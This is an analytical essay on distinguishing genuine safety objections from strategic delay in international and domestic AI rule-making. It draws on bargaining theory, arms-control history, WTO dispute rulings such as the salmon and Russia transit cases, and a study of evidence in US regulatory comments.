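# Telling genuine safety objections from strategic obstruction in AI governance

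## The problem and the ideas needed to approach it

Governments and companies often oppose a proposed rule, or ask for more time, because they say it is unsafe, violates sovereignty or treats them unfairly. Negotiators have long heard such objections in arms control and trade, and they now hear them in talks about artificial intelligence. An objection can be principled or a form of strategic obstruction, even when the wording is identical. It is principled if those raising it would accept the rule once the stated problem was solved. It is strategic obstruction if they have other reasons for opposing or slowing the rule and would still resist it after the problem was solved.

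In an invented example, thirty governments are negotiating a rule for the largest AI models. Any developer that trains one would have to admit international inspectors, who could read the training records and test the finished model. One delegation objects that inspectors would learn how its engineers built the model and where the safeguards are weak, and that anyone who got hold of the inspectors' notes could build a dangerous copy. It asks the conference to delay the rule for a year while experts study the matter.

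Real governments hold similar positions. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. The worry also has a technical basis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that many ways of checking compliance need substantial access to data centres, and recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites to limit what inspectors see. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that a monitor checking a single training run might learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. So the delegation may well be right about the leak, but its reason for raising the objection is still an open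 question.

### Four kinds of objector

A principled objector would sign a rule that prevented the leak. Researchers are already working on such fixes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines ways to check that developers follow rules on models, data and code while protecting trade secrets, state secrets and personal data. One method uses analog sensors on AI chips to account for the computing done. Many of the engineering problems remain open, so a sincere delegation might need the year.

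A hard bargainer also wants an agreement, but on better terms. It might settle for two inspections a year where the draft has five, and cite the leak to argue for the lower number. Holding out can still leave it without a deal on the disputed issue. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspectors.

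A party engages in false negotiation when it plays for time by taking part in talks that it intends to reach no agreement for now. *False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2013) describes a company that dislikes a regulator's demands and knows that the official's term is about to end. The company stalls, hoping for a more amenable successor. It stays in the talks because the government might respond to a walkout by passing harsher legislation or striking a deal with a competitor. The delegation in the example could be waiting for an election in a rival capital or the completion of its own next model.

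A government that opposes any rule would reject every inspection scheme the other governments could accept, now or later. If engineers closed the leak, it would raise another objection. It asks for a year of study because it wants a year without a rule, and because asking for study looks better than refusing.

### What each side gets without a deal

The four differ mainly in how they compare an agreement with having none. Bargaining theorists call what a party gets without an agreement its outside option, or its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). A party should accept only terms that are better than its outside option, and the range of possible agreement is the set of terms that meet this test for every party.

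Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, illustrates this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, it costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so neither will accept less than $30, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of that range, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, is the total cost they avoid by agreeing.

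Fearon used this result against writers who explained wars by deadlock, where at least one party prefers no agreement to anything the others would accept. He argued that if war harms both sides and the prize can be divided, some bargain that both prefer to war should exist. But his argument assumes that failure to agree is harmful, and failed talks about an AI rule may do the objector no harm. Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, to constrain them by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. In Fearon's notation, such a state's cost of failure is negative, and if its gain from having no rule exceeds what the others lose, the range of mutually acceptable bargains disappears. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the practical point that both sides have to be open in principle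 to some deal before anyone works out how to prove compliance without helping spies.

With a change, Fearon's example also covers a party that is playing for time. Suppose one player learns that a softer opponent will take over next year and concede $80, and that waiting will cost her $5. Waiting is then worth $75 to her. Her present opponent can get $30 by fighting, so he will never concede more than $70, and no split today suits them both. She keeps talking so that he doesn't find this out, since he would do better to fight now for $30 than to be replaced by someone who settles for $20.

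Her advantage rests on private information, meaning what a party knows about its own position and the others cannot see. The delegation knows how sensitive its training records are, when its next model is due and what instructions came from its capital. Fearon's central observation is that parties often gain by misreporting such things, so what they say is weak evidence. Even a principled objector has trouble getting anyone to believe in a real leak, because a hard bargainer would exaggerate one.

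Outsiders sometimes never learn whether a party acted in good faith. In 2017 Amazon invited bids to host a second headquarters, and 238 North American cities and regions responded. The company gained publicity and confidential infrastructure plans, then chose the two most obvious sites, near New York and Washington. *Avoid Bad-Faith Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, treats the contest as a possible sham but concedes that nobody outside the company knows whether it considered each bid with an open mind.

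### Blocking within the rules

How much an objector can achieve also depends on the decision procedure. Under a consensus rule, one party's formal objection blocks a decision, so the delegation in the example would need no allies. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, operates by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven states proposed negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

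The proposal failed because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference instead gave an expert group two years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States said it preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups complain of obstruction, mostly by Russia, and adds that the leading developers of AI weapons want more freedom to act. Both accounts may be true. A government that believes existing law is enough and also wants more freedom to act would behave in Geneva just as these governments did.

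Withholding consent broke no rule. Obstruction is often lawful and occasionally justified. A small delegation that receives a forty-page text the night before a decision has good reason to slow the process by any means the procedure allows, whatever reason it gives publicly. Some proposed rules are bad and deserve to fail. Conduct is strategic obstruction when the stated reason for it differs from the real one, whether or not the conduct is wrong.

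### Mixed motives and divided governments

Real parties seldom fit one description. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) identifies three aims that states pursue in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. It argues that successful agreements served several of these aims at once. A delegation seeking an advantage may therefore still sign an agreement, while another may attend talks with little wish to cooperate. Motives also change during negotiations. Glozman and colleagues point out that a sincere negotiator may find that stalling brings better results, and an insincere one may receive an offer good enough to accept.

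An objection can be both true and tactical. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Daley stresses that the effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents could pick the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. He expects similar disputes over limits on AI training, where some technical challenges will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill an agreement.

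A delegation represents a government whose members may disagree with one another. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, therefore recommends referring to the state as "they", never "it". His main evidence is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where the West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra public stimulus worth one per cent of national product. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, but he privately favoured the measure, as did officials in his own office and the Economics Ministry. The Finance Ministry and the central bank opposed it, and foreign pressure helped him overcome their opposition. An observer who took his public reluctance at face value would have wrongly concluded that he didn't want the stimulus. American negotiators, similarly, occasionally invited foreign colleagues to press Washington harder on oil imports.

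The objecting delegation could be just as divided. Engineers at the country's AI safety institute may fear the leak, while the industry ministry wants a year's grace for a domestic developer and the diplomats want a treaty. A large company can have the same mix of safety researchers, lobbyists and lawyers. Division at home also gives negotiators a stock excuse, "I could never get it accepted at home". Putnam treats this as a source of bargaining strength, since a negotiator with little room to concede is harder to push. The excuse is sometimes true, but outsiders may struggle to tell a government that cannot deliver from one that will not, particularly as negotiators can blame parliament for their own choices.

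### Two ways to get it wrong

The other governments in the example can err by overriding a sound objection or by indulging an obstructor.

If they override a sound objection, the rule takes effect and the leak happens. The agreement itself may then fail. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models an arms deal as workable only if monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating and doesn't give the monitoring side too large a military advantage. If inspections reveal too much, the inspecting state has a reason to break the deal and exploit what it has learnt. Misreading the objector can do even more harm. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman conclude that it had nothing to hide and feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein from within. The inspections therefore never convinced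 the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war of 2003.

Accommodating an obstructor delays the rule, and most of the harm falls on the people the rule would protect. Developers train another year's models without inspection. The obstructing delegation can come back with a new request, and other governments learn that they can delay a rule by making a safety argument. In Geneva, the physicist Max Tegmark, a campaigner for AI safety, complained that states had settled for talking about autonomous weapons for a fourteenth year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

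With a stricter standard of proof for objections, governments accept fewer obstructive objections but reject more genuine ones. They can avoid part of this trade-off here because the delegation has made two separate requests. If the leak is real but the delegation is also stalling, the governments can fix the rule without granting the extra year.

Accusing an objector of bad faith can also be a tactic. The charge is easy to make, and the accused can hardly disprove it because the evidence is information only it holds. The charge also shifts the discussion from what inspectors would see to what sort of government is objecting, and it discourages other critics from speaking up. Supporters of a rule have interests too. A rival state that hopes to learn something from inspections has a strong reason to dismiss worries about espionage as a pretext, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspection teams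 may include spies. An accuser with a stake in the outcome may still be right, but the accusation needs evidence just as the objection does.

An analyst can gather that evidence in stages, first checking whether inspectors would really learn what the delegation says and whether a better design could prevent the leak. The analyst can then ask who gains from a year's delay, compare the delegation's statements with any steps it has taken that required a sacrifice, and examine its conduct in the negotiations. Psychologists have studied such conduct by giving some negotiators an incentive to avoid a deal. The most direct check is to offer a rule without the leak and see whether the delegation accepts. Objections about sovereignty and fairness need separate handling because it is harder to say what would satisfy them. Disputes over AI laws show how the same checks work on companies and legislators.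 The last stage is to combine the findings into a judgement and choose a response while the motive is still uncertain. Stephen Stedman faced this problem in his work on "spoilers", the parties that set out to wreck peace agreements.

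## Judging the objection before judging the objector

An objection has merit if the problem is real and serious enough to justify what the objector asks for. The delegation's reasons for raising the problem do not affect whether inspectors would learn enough for someone to copy its model. A delegation that wants a year without any rule can still be right about the leak, just as opponents of a nuclear test ban were right that explosions could be muffled. A delegation that would gladly sign can also be wrong, because its engineers have misunderstood what inspectors would see.

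It makes sense to examine an objection's merit first because outsiders can assess it. They can read the draft, walk through the inspection procedure and ask security engineers what a thief could do with the notes, whereas most evidence of motive is in the objector's capital. The answer is also useful whatever the motive, since governments should close a real leak even if the objector pointed it out in bad faith. If outsiders start with motive and come to see the delegation as an obstructor, they may wrongly assume that its technical estimates are inflated too.

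### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule often has both moral and commercial supporters. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how Yandle learned this as an economist reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. Some industry representatives, whom he had expected to resent costly rules, were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

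Bootleggers' support for a ban on Sunday liquor sales doesn't show whether the ban is good policy, but their interest does help explain the form a rule takes. Yandle (1999), in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, observes that a Baptist might welcome a ban on Sunday drinking, but a bootlegger would not, because he wants less competition, not less drinking. Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the exhaust gases, even if the plant burned clean coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated alongside most environmental groups. Miners of low-sulphur coal in the West had no reason to celebrate, since a plant that bought their cleaner fuel still had to pay for the scrubber.

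An analyst in 1977 could have accepted that sulphur pollution is harmful and still asked why a plant burning low-sulphur coal needed a scrubber. Each detail of the delegation's request needs the same scrutiny. A real leak may justify strict control of the inspectors' notes, but an exemption for models already in training would need a separate justification. Yandle lists lighter treatment for existing plants as one sign that commercial interests helped shape a rule.

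Yandle wrote mainly about coalitions in favour of rules, but the same mixture can oppose one. Under the 1997 Kyoto climate protocol, the United States hoped to meet part of its commitment by buying emission credits abroad. European leaders objected that it should make painful cuts itself, and Yandle saw this as an attempt to raise a rival's costs. Even if he was right about their motives, governments still had to work out whether the credits would represent real cuts in emissions. His theory is a poor basis for accusing anyone in particular. By his own account, bootleggers and Baptists are everywhere. Many sound objections have a bootlegger behind them, so an analyst learns little about an objection by finding one there.

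### Four questions from a dispute about salmon

Examining an objection's merits takes time, and a party that wants delay can raise ten objections and leave others to spend a month on each. Governments therefore need a procedure that makes the objector do some of the work. Trade lawyers have one because they face a similar problem when a government restricts food imports on health grounds, which may keep out disease or shield domestic producers from competition. Course material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) describes an unnecessary health restriction as a very effective protectionist device because its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge.

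The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) limits such restrictions by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each government decides how much risk to accept but must be able to defend the measures it uses to stay within that level. If another member complains, a panel hears the case, and in the 1990s either side could then appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body.

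Canada brought a case of this kind against Australia, which had banned imports of uncooked salmon since 1975 to keep out fish diseases. In 1995 Australian quarantine officials drafted a report recommending the admission of ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but their final report, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban. The appeal ruling, the WTO's *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), went through the agreement's requirements in turn.

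Australia first had to produce a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that this meant naming the diseases and the harm they would do, evaluating how likely they were to arrive and spread, and repeating that evaluation for each protective measure the government might use. Australia's report named 24 diseases but did not adequately evaluate their likelihood, and in places it stated only that harm was possible. One expert told the panel that the report gave more weight to unknowns than the 1995 draft had, which moved its conclusion towards "unacceptable". The officials had also listed ways to reduce the overall risk without properly comparing how well they worked.

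The standard is easier to meet than it sounds. A government cannot rely on a mere possibility of harm, but it may describe the likelihood in words rather than numbers, and the risk need not reach any minimum size. It may also use an assessment from another country or an international organisation, which would help a small delegation with no security laboratory of its own.

For the AI rule, the corresponding question is what would leak, to whom, and how likely a leak is under each way of running inspections. "Inspectors could steal the model" states only a possibility. A usable assessment would treat the training records separately from the notes on weak safeguards, because a thief could use each differently. It would then compare the chance of theft if inspectors take notes home, if they work only in a guarded room, and if they receive only test results.

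Evidence about a new technology is often thin. When the science is insufficient, the SPS Agreement lets a government adopt a provisional measure, provided that it seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The other governments could offer the delegation its year of study on similar terms. The delegation would have to say which experiments it plans, who will run them and what result would lead it to drop the objection.

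Whether a measure is needed depends on its aim. Australia had declared that it wanted to reduce the risk of disease to "very low levels", though not to zero, yet a complete ban on the fish amounted to a zero-risk policy. The Appellate Body insisted that Australia could choose its own aim and that no panel could substitute another. But it treated the ban as only a means to that aim, and it noted that a measure stricter than the government's own aim required could break the rule against unnecessary restrictions. A government cannot avoid this comparison by keeping its aim vague, because a panel may then infer the aim from the measure itself.

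An analyst can ask the delegation how much risk of a leak it would accept, and whether reaching that level requires a year's delay. If it would accept the risk it already runs with its own contractors, the other governments can judge an inspection scheme by that standard. If it will not name a level, they can look at the risks it takes elsewhere.

Some objectors argue instead that the rule is unnecessary. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of torts, contracts and crime can already deal with AI, and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench large incumbents. Russia made a similar argument about humanitarian law and autonomous weapons. To test such an argument, an analyst can list the harms that the new rule addresses and check which existing law covers each. A court can award compensation after a model has caused damage, but that does not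 let anyone examine the model beforehand. Dickinson's argument is therefore weaker against the inspection rule than it would be against a special law on fraud by chatbot. Dickinson is a law professor, but the test would give the same result if a company with billions at stake made his argument.

Even a measure that achieves its aim may do more damage than necessary. Under the SPS Agreement, a restriction goes too far if another measure meets all three conditions: it is reasonably available, achieves the government's chosen level of protection and restricts trade significantly less. Australia's own officials had listed five options, from heat treatment to simple gutting. The panel concluded that a less restrictive option would be enough, but the Appellate Body reversed this finding because the panel had compared the options with Australia's heat-treatment requirement instead of with the ban.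 The Appellate Body could not settle the point itself because nobody had worked out how much protection each option would give.

Australia eventually adopted a milder measure under pressure. According to Farmers Weekly's *Australia backs down on salmon imports*, Canada threatened a 100 per cent surtax on A$60 million worth of Australian goods. In July 1999 Australia agreed to admit salmon that exporters had beheaded, gutted and washed, subject to inspection. These terms resembled the 1995 draft. Australian growers, whose industry was worth A$120 million, said the decision was like letting in foot-and-mouth disease. The growers had an obvious interest in objecting, as Australia did in avoiding the surtax, but neither interest settles whether the new safeguards were good enough.

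In the AI case, the analyst would look for an inspection design that prevents the leak and weakens the rule less than a year's delay would. Guarded reading rooms and sensors on AI chips are two candidates. A design has to be ready for use and reduce the risk to the level the delegation says it can accept. If the sensors do not yet work, they do not resolve the objection. Even if the delegation has not compared the designs, supporters of the rule cannot assume that one of them is good enough until someone has tested it.

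Australia's treatment of other fish did the most to undermine its case. It kept out salmon but admitted live ornamental fish and frozen herring for bait, even though the evidence suggested these were at least as risky. A complainant can make this comparison without finding an identical case, since the Appellate Body considered one shared disease sufficient. It also agreed with the panel that the difference in treatment was arbitrary or unjustifiable.

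It then considered whether the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, weighing several warning signs together, including the unjustified difference, its size, the lack of a proper risk assessment and the unexplained change of mind between the draft and final reports. It gave little weight to doubts about how strictly Australia controlled the movement of salmon within its own borders. It refused to count discrimination between salmon and other fish separately, because that only restated the unjustified difference. It ruled against Australia on this evidence without finding that Canadian salmon was safe or requiring proof of what the officials were thinking, although the panel suspected pressure from the domestic salmon industry.

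The analyst should ask the delegation whether it already tolerates similar risks. If its leading developer stores the model with a foreign cloud company and lets customers' auditors read the same training records, the delegation should explain why an international inspector would be more dangerous. There may be a good answer, for instance that the developer can choose its auditors and sue them. Without one, the inconsistency weakens the objection and provides some evidence about motive. The analyst should count the inconsistency only once, even if critics describe it in several ways. A missing risk assessment is weaker evidence of motive here than it was against Australia, because a small delegation may lack the staff to produce one, while Australia had a quarantine service and more than a year between its two reports.

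### Claims of national security

WTO panels ask less of a government that pleads national security. In 2016 Russia required road and rail freight from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia through Belarus instead of directly, and to carry special seals. It also barred some goods unless it granted an exception. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked a clause of the main trade treaty that lets a member protect its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the treaty let it decide for itself what those interests were and what it had to do to protect them.

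In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel explained how far it could review a government's claim to be protecting its security interests. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found one because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. It also required good faith. Here that means using an exception honestly, whereas the duty to bargain in good faith in labour and international law concerns conduct in talks. A government may define its own security interests but may not relabel ordinary trade interests to escape its obligations. It must describe the interests clearly enough to show that they are real, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also be plausible as protection, which requires a real connection with the emergency.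 If they meet that test, the government alone decides whether they are necessary.

Russia passed the test, though it had only alluded to the security of its border. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" in circumstances so close to war. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were a direct response to that agreement, but considered this only part of the explanation, because it could not separate Ukraine's turn towards the EU from the events that led to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a critique of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and doubts that they were plausible or in good faith. The panel's reasoning leaves room for such motives. A minimum test of plausibility rejects a security claim unrelated to any threat, but a government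 that faces a real threat and also wants a commercial advantage will pass.

If the delegation adds that inspections endanger its national security, an analyst can ask which interest it means and how the request would protect that interest. A request to keep inspectors out of a data centre that also does military work would pass easily, but a request to exempt every commercial chatbot made in the country would need a lot of explanation. In peacetime the delegation should also have to say more than Russia did. Passing this test would show only that the claim is not an obvious pretext, and the other governments would still need the salmon questions to find out how large the risk is.

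### Where the trade analogy fails

The salmon questions apply to a government that imposes a restriction, but the delegation is resisting one. An analyst who questions only the delegation examines only one side of the dispute, so supporters of the inspection rule should also have to say what danger the rule reduces and by how much, whether a lighter rule would be enough, and whether they accept similar dangers elsewhere.

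Trade panels can also draw on shared methods. International bodies publish standards for food safety and techniques for assessing animal diseases, but AI negotiators have little comparable. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that legislators have no standard method for comparing AI policies, and argues that any such method contains value judgements. The paper's tool scores how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five aims, including safety, national security and industrial policy. An analyst could use it to check whether an amendment presented as a safety measure is mostly industrial policy. The tool does not assess whether a policy would work, so it could not help estimate the chance of a leak.

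Access to evidence is a harder problem. The salmon panel consulted scientists, and the panel in the Russian case adopted special procedures for confidential business information. The delegation may be unable to prove that its training records are sensitive without showing them to the people it fears. If the other governments demanded full proof, they would then reject a sound objection because the records really were sensitive. They could instead propose that a few experts acceptable to both sides examine a sample under guard. If the delegation refuses, the governments will have to judge with less evidence, and the refusal could come from caution as easily as from a weak case.

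Letting each country choose its own level of risk is also harder to defend for AI. Australia's policy on fish disease mainly affected Australia and its trading partners, but a country that tolerates dangerous AI models may expose people everywhere. Litigation is also slow. Canada requested consultations in October 1995, according to the Australian foreign ministry's case history, *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*, and the two governments confirmed their settlement in a letter of May 2000, *Dispute Settlement* (2000). Few AI rules would still fit the technology after more than four years, and governments negotiating by consensus have no tribunal to turn to.

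### Evidence in American comments on AI rules

US federal agencies generally have to invite written comments before they issue a rule, and anyone may send one. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence such comments contain when the subject is AI. The researchers collected 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information, from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

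The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against about a hundred documents marked by hand. It then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. The statistical comparison adjusted for comment length, since longer comments cite more sources, and for differences between dockets and between organisations that comment repeatedly.

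Comments from governments, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents as businesses did.

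Critics often accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies achieve it by overwhelming agencies with technical evidence in comments. They noticed instead that business comments are thinly sourced, which they see as in conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They regard those calls as a potential delaying tactic. Some companies may be using them that way, but citation counts cannot establish this. Private individuals cited 38 per cent fewer sources than businesses, and that is no reason to think them less sincere. The researchers also did not record which policies a comment supported, so a poorly sourced business comment may have been in favour of the rule.

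Companies can have innocent reasons for citing little. A developer's best evidence may be its own unpublished test results. It may leave the legal argument to its trade association, which Tran and colleagues consider likely. Some of the websites it cites may host serious technical reports, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know what the sites contain.

A long list of references can mislead too, since a well-funded obstructor can pay someone to compile it. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. They included universities and civil-society groups as well as companies and trade associations. What a source contains and who produced it matter more than the number of sources. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, in which opponents of US tobacco rules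 relied more than supporters on sources that had a conflict of interest or had not been peer reviewed.

An agency that receives an unsourced warning from a developer can ask for the test results behind it. If the developer supplies them, the agency can check how likely the harm is and whether a different rule would avoid it. If the developer refuses, whether to hide a weak case or to protect a trade secret, the warning remains unsupported.

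## Working out who gains from delay

A developer can give an agency every test result it asks for and still profit from each month the agency spends reading them. So after judging an objection on its merits, an analyst also needs to work out how the objector would fare if the rule were delayed, changed or never adopted.

The analyst can start by estimating what the objector would get from the rule as drafted, from the rule amended to meet the objection, and from no rule. In the inspection example, the delegation's country risks a leak under the draft and has the trouble of hosting inspectors, but rival countries' developers are inspected too. The amended rule keeps that benefit and prevents the leak. Without a rule, neither the country nor its rivals have to host inspectors.

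How the delegation's government ranks these outcomes matters more than exact figures. If it likes the amended rule best, no rule next and the draft least, it gains from a fix and has good reason to help design one. If it prefers no rule even to the amended version, closing the leak will not win its support. If it prefers even the draft to no rule, it may press its objection hard, but it would lose if the talks collapsed.

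Company accounts, government contracts, announced product plans and official forecasts of compliance costs help with the estimates. The analyst should also include the rule's effect on competitors. If a government is divided, the analyst should make separate estimates for, say, the industry ministry and the safety institute, and judge which of them writes the delegation's instructions.

### Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma

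Game theorists distinguish Deadlock, in which at least one party is better off without an agreement, from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides want a deal but each is tempted to cheat on it. Suppose two governments are considering a limit on the size of AI models. The table gives one government's payoff from each outcome, and the other's payoffs mirror it. The Deadlock figures come from Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a teaching page that uses failed disarmament talks as its example.

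| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the limit and the other keeps it | 3 | 3 |
| Both keep the limit | 2 | 1 |
| Both ignore the limit | 1 | 2 |
| It keeps the limit and the other ignores it | 0 | 0 |

In both games a government does better by ignoring the limit, whatever the other government does. If they play only once, both ignore it, and an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which game they are in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they get 1 each when they could have had 2, so both would welcome inspections that made cheating easy to detect. In Deadlock they already get 2 each, and reliable inspections would only help enforce an agreement that leaves them worse off.

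*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider Deadlock, in which states have no common interest, before asking why they failed to act on one. This advice could save negotiators from working for years on inspection technology for a government that wants no limit. But an analyst who applies it too readily will blame obstruction for negotiations that failed for other reasons.

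A government can also be in Deadlock over one version of a rule but not another. The delegation may prefer no rule to the draft simply because of the leak. To show that a government is in Deadlock, the analyst has to establish that it prefers no rule even to the best version the other governments would accept.

### A year's delay in figures

Companies can seldom veto a law, so a firm that would prefer no rule may still have to choose between accepting one now and accepting it later. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year without a rule and would earn 8 a year under the amended rule. Stalling costs it 1 a year in lobbying, legal fees and damage to its reputation. The analyst looks five years ahead and, for simplicity, counts later earnings at full value.

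If the firm accepts the amended rule now, it earns 5 × 8 = 40. If it stalls for one year and then accepts, it earns 10 − 1 = 9 in the first year and 4 × 8 = 32 in the remaining four, or 41 in total. It gains 1 by stalling, even though the amendment has solved the problem it complained about.

Stalling may also anger legislators. Suppose it creates a probability *p* of a harsher rule, under which the firm would earn only 4 a year. The harsher rule would cost the firm 4 a year for four years, so its expected earnings from stalling fall to 41 − 16*p*. This equals 40 when *p* is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, so the firm has no incentive to stall if the risk is any higher.

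The break-even risk is low because the firm would gain for one year and could lose for four. If the rule lasted only two years, the harsher version would cost the firm 4 in total, and the firm would gain from stalling as long as the risk was below one in four. A credible threat of a harsher rule therefore deters a firm most when the rule will last a long time.

Stalling can also bring better terms. Suppose a year's resistance has a probability *q* of producing a milder rule worth 9 a year. This adds 4*q* to the expected earnings from stalling, making them 41 + 4*q* − 16*p*. With an even chance of the milder rule, the firm could tolerate a risk of up to 3/16, or about 19 per cent, of the harsher one. A firm that cares only about terms would make the same calculation but leave out the extra year's profit.

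### Why sincere parties hold out

Parties that want an agreement also have reason to delay it. In the 1980s, theorists of international cooperation argued that states cooperate more easily under a long "shadow of the future", meaning that they care about the future and expect to keep dealing with one another. A state that cheats loses the later benefits of cooperation, so the more it values those benefits, the less it wants to cheat.

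*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) accepts this argument about enforcement but points out that states first have to bargain over which agreement to enforce. The longer an agreement will last, the more a state gains from better terms. A long shadow of the future can therefore make an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both would rather have either deal than none. They hold out until one gives in, and meanwhile both are worse off without an agreement. Economists call this a war of attrition. Once they settle, the states play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could cheat and the other could retaliate.

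Let *x* be the first state's yearly benefit from the deal it prefers and *y* its benefit from the other deal. The second state gets 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*. Having no agreement costs the two states *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> a year, and *r* is the rate at which they discount future benefits. A state that wins the contest gains *x* − *y* every year, which is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* today. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

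*t* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − (*x* − *y*)]).

The delay grows as the two deals move further apart and shrinks as states lose more from having no agreement. It also grows as *r* falls, because patient states value winning more and lose less by conceding later.

Fearon gives an example in which winning is 20 per cent better than giving in and the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is then one year, and the chance of a settlement within that year is about 63 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected delay doubles to two years and the chance of a settlement in the first year falls to about 39 per cent. These figures describe the model's slowest solution. In other solutions, one side may concede immediately.

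In one model of bargaining, two states may delay a deal even though neither wants the talks to fail. A delegation that expects an AI treaty to last for decades could therefore spend a year fighting over who appoints the inspectors and still intend to sign. If neither side knows how much the other needs a deal, the state that needs it least holds out longest. Waiting then becomes a credible signal of a strong bargaining position, because it also hurts the state that waits.

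Talks can also lack substance because both sides doubt that any agreement would be enforceable. Fearon expects states in this position to sign vague declarations, discuss how to improve monitoring, or not bargain at all. Governments that want an AI treaty but don't believe anyone could verify it might do the same.

Even when the archives are open, scholars can disagree about which explanation fits. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes that the United States was in Deadlock in the 1955 disarmament talks, while Fearon suggests it was holding out for better terms in the wider Cold War.

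The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can compromise between the two, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction about delay when they can. If each side knows what the other wants, most models predict immediate agreement. If the sides have private information, some models predict long delays and others predict almost none.

In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others reaching an agreement without it. During negotiations over the Single European Act, a 1986 treaty on the European common market, France and Germany threatened to form a free trade area between themselves whenever talks with Britain stalled. Such a threat is less effective against a country whose participation is essential, such as one that is home to several leading AI developers. A consensus rule protects smaller countries from being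 excluded too, unless the others are willing to negotiate elsewhere.

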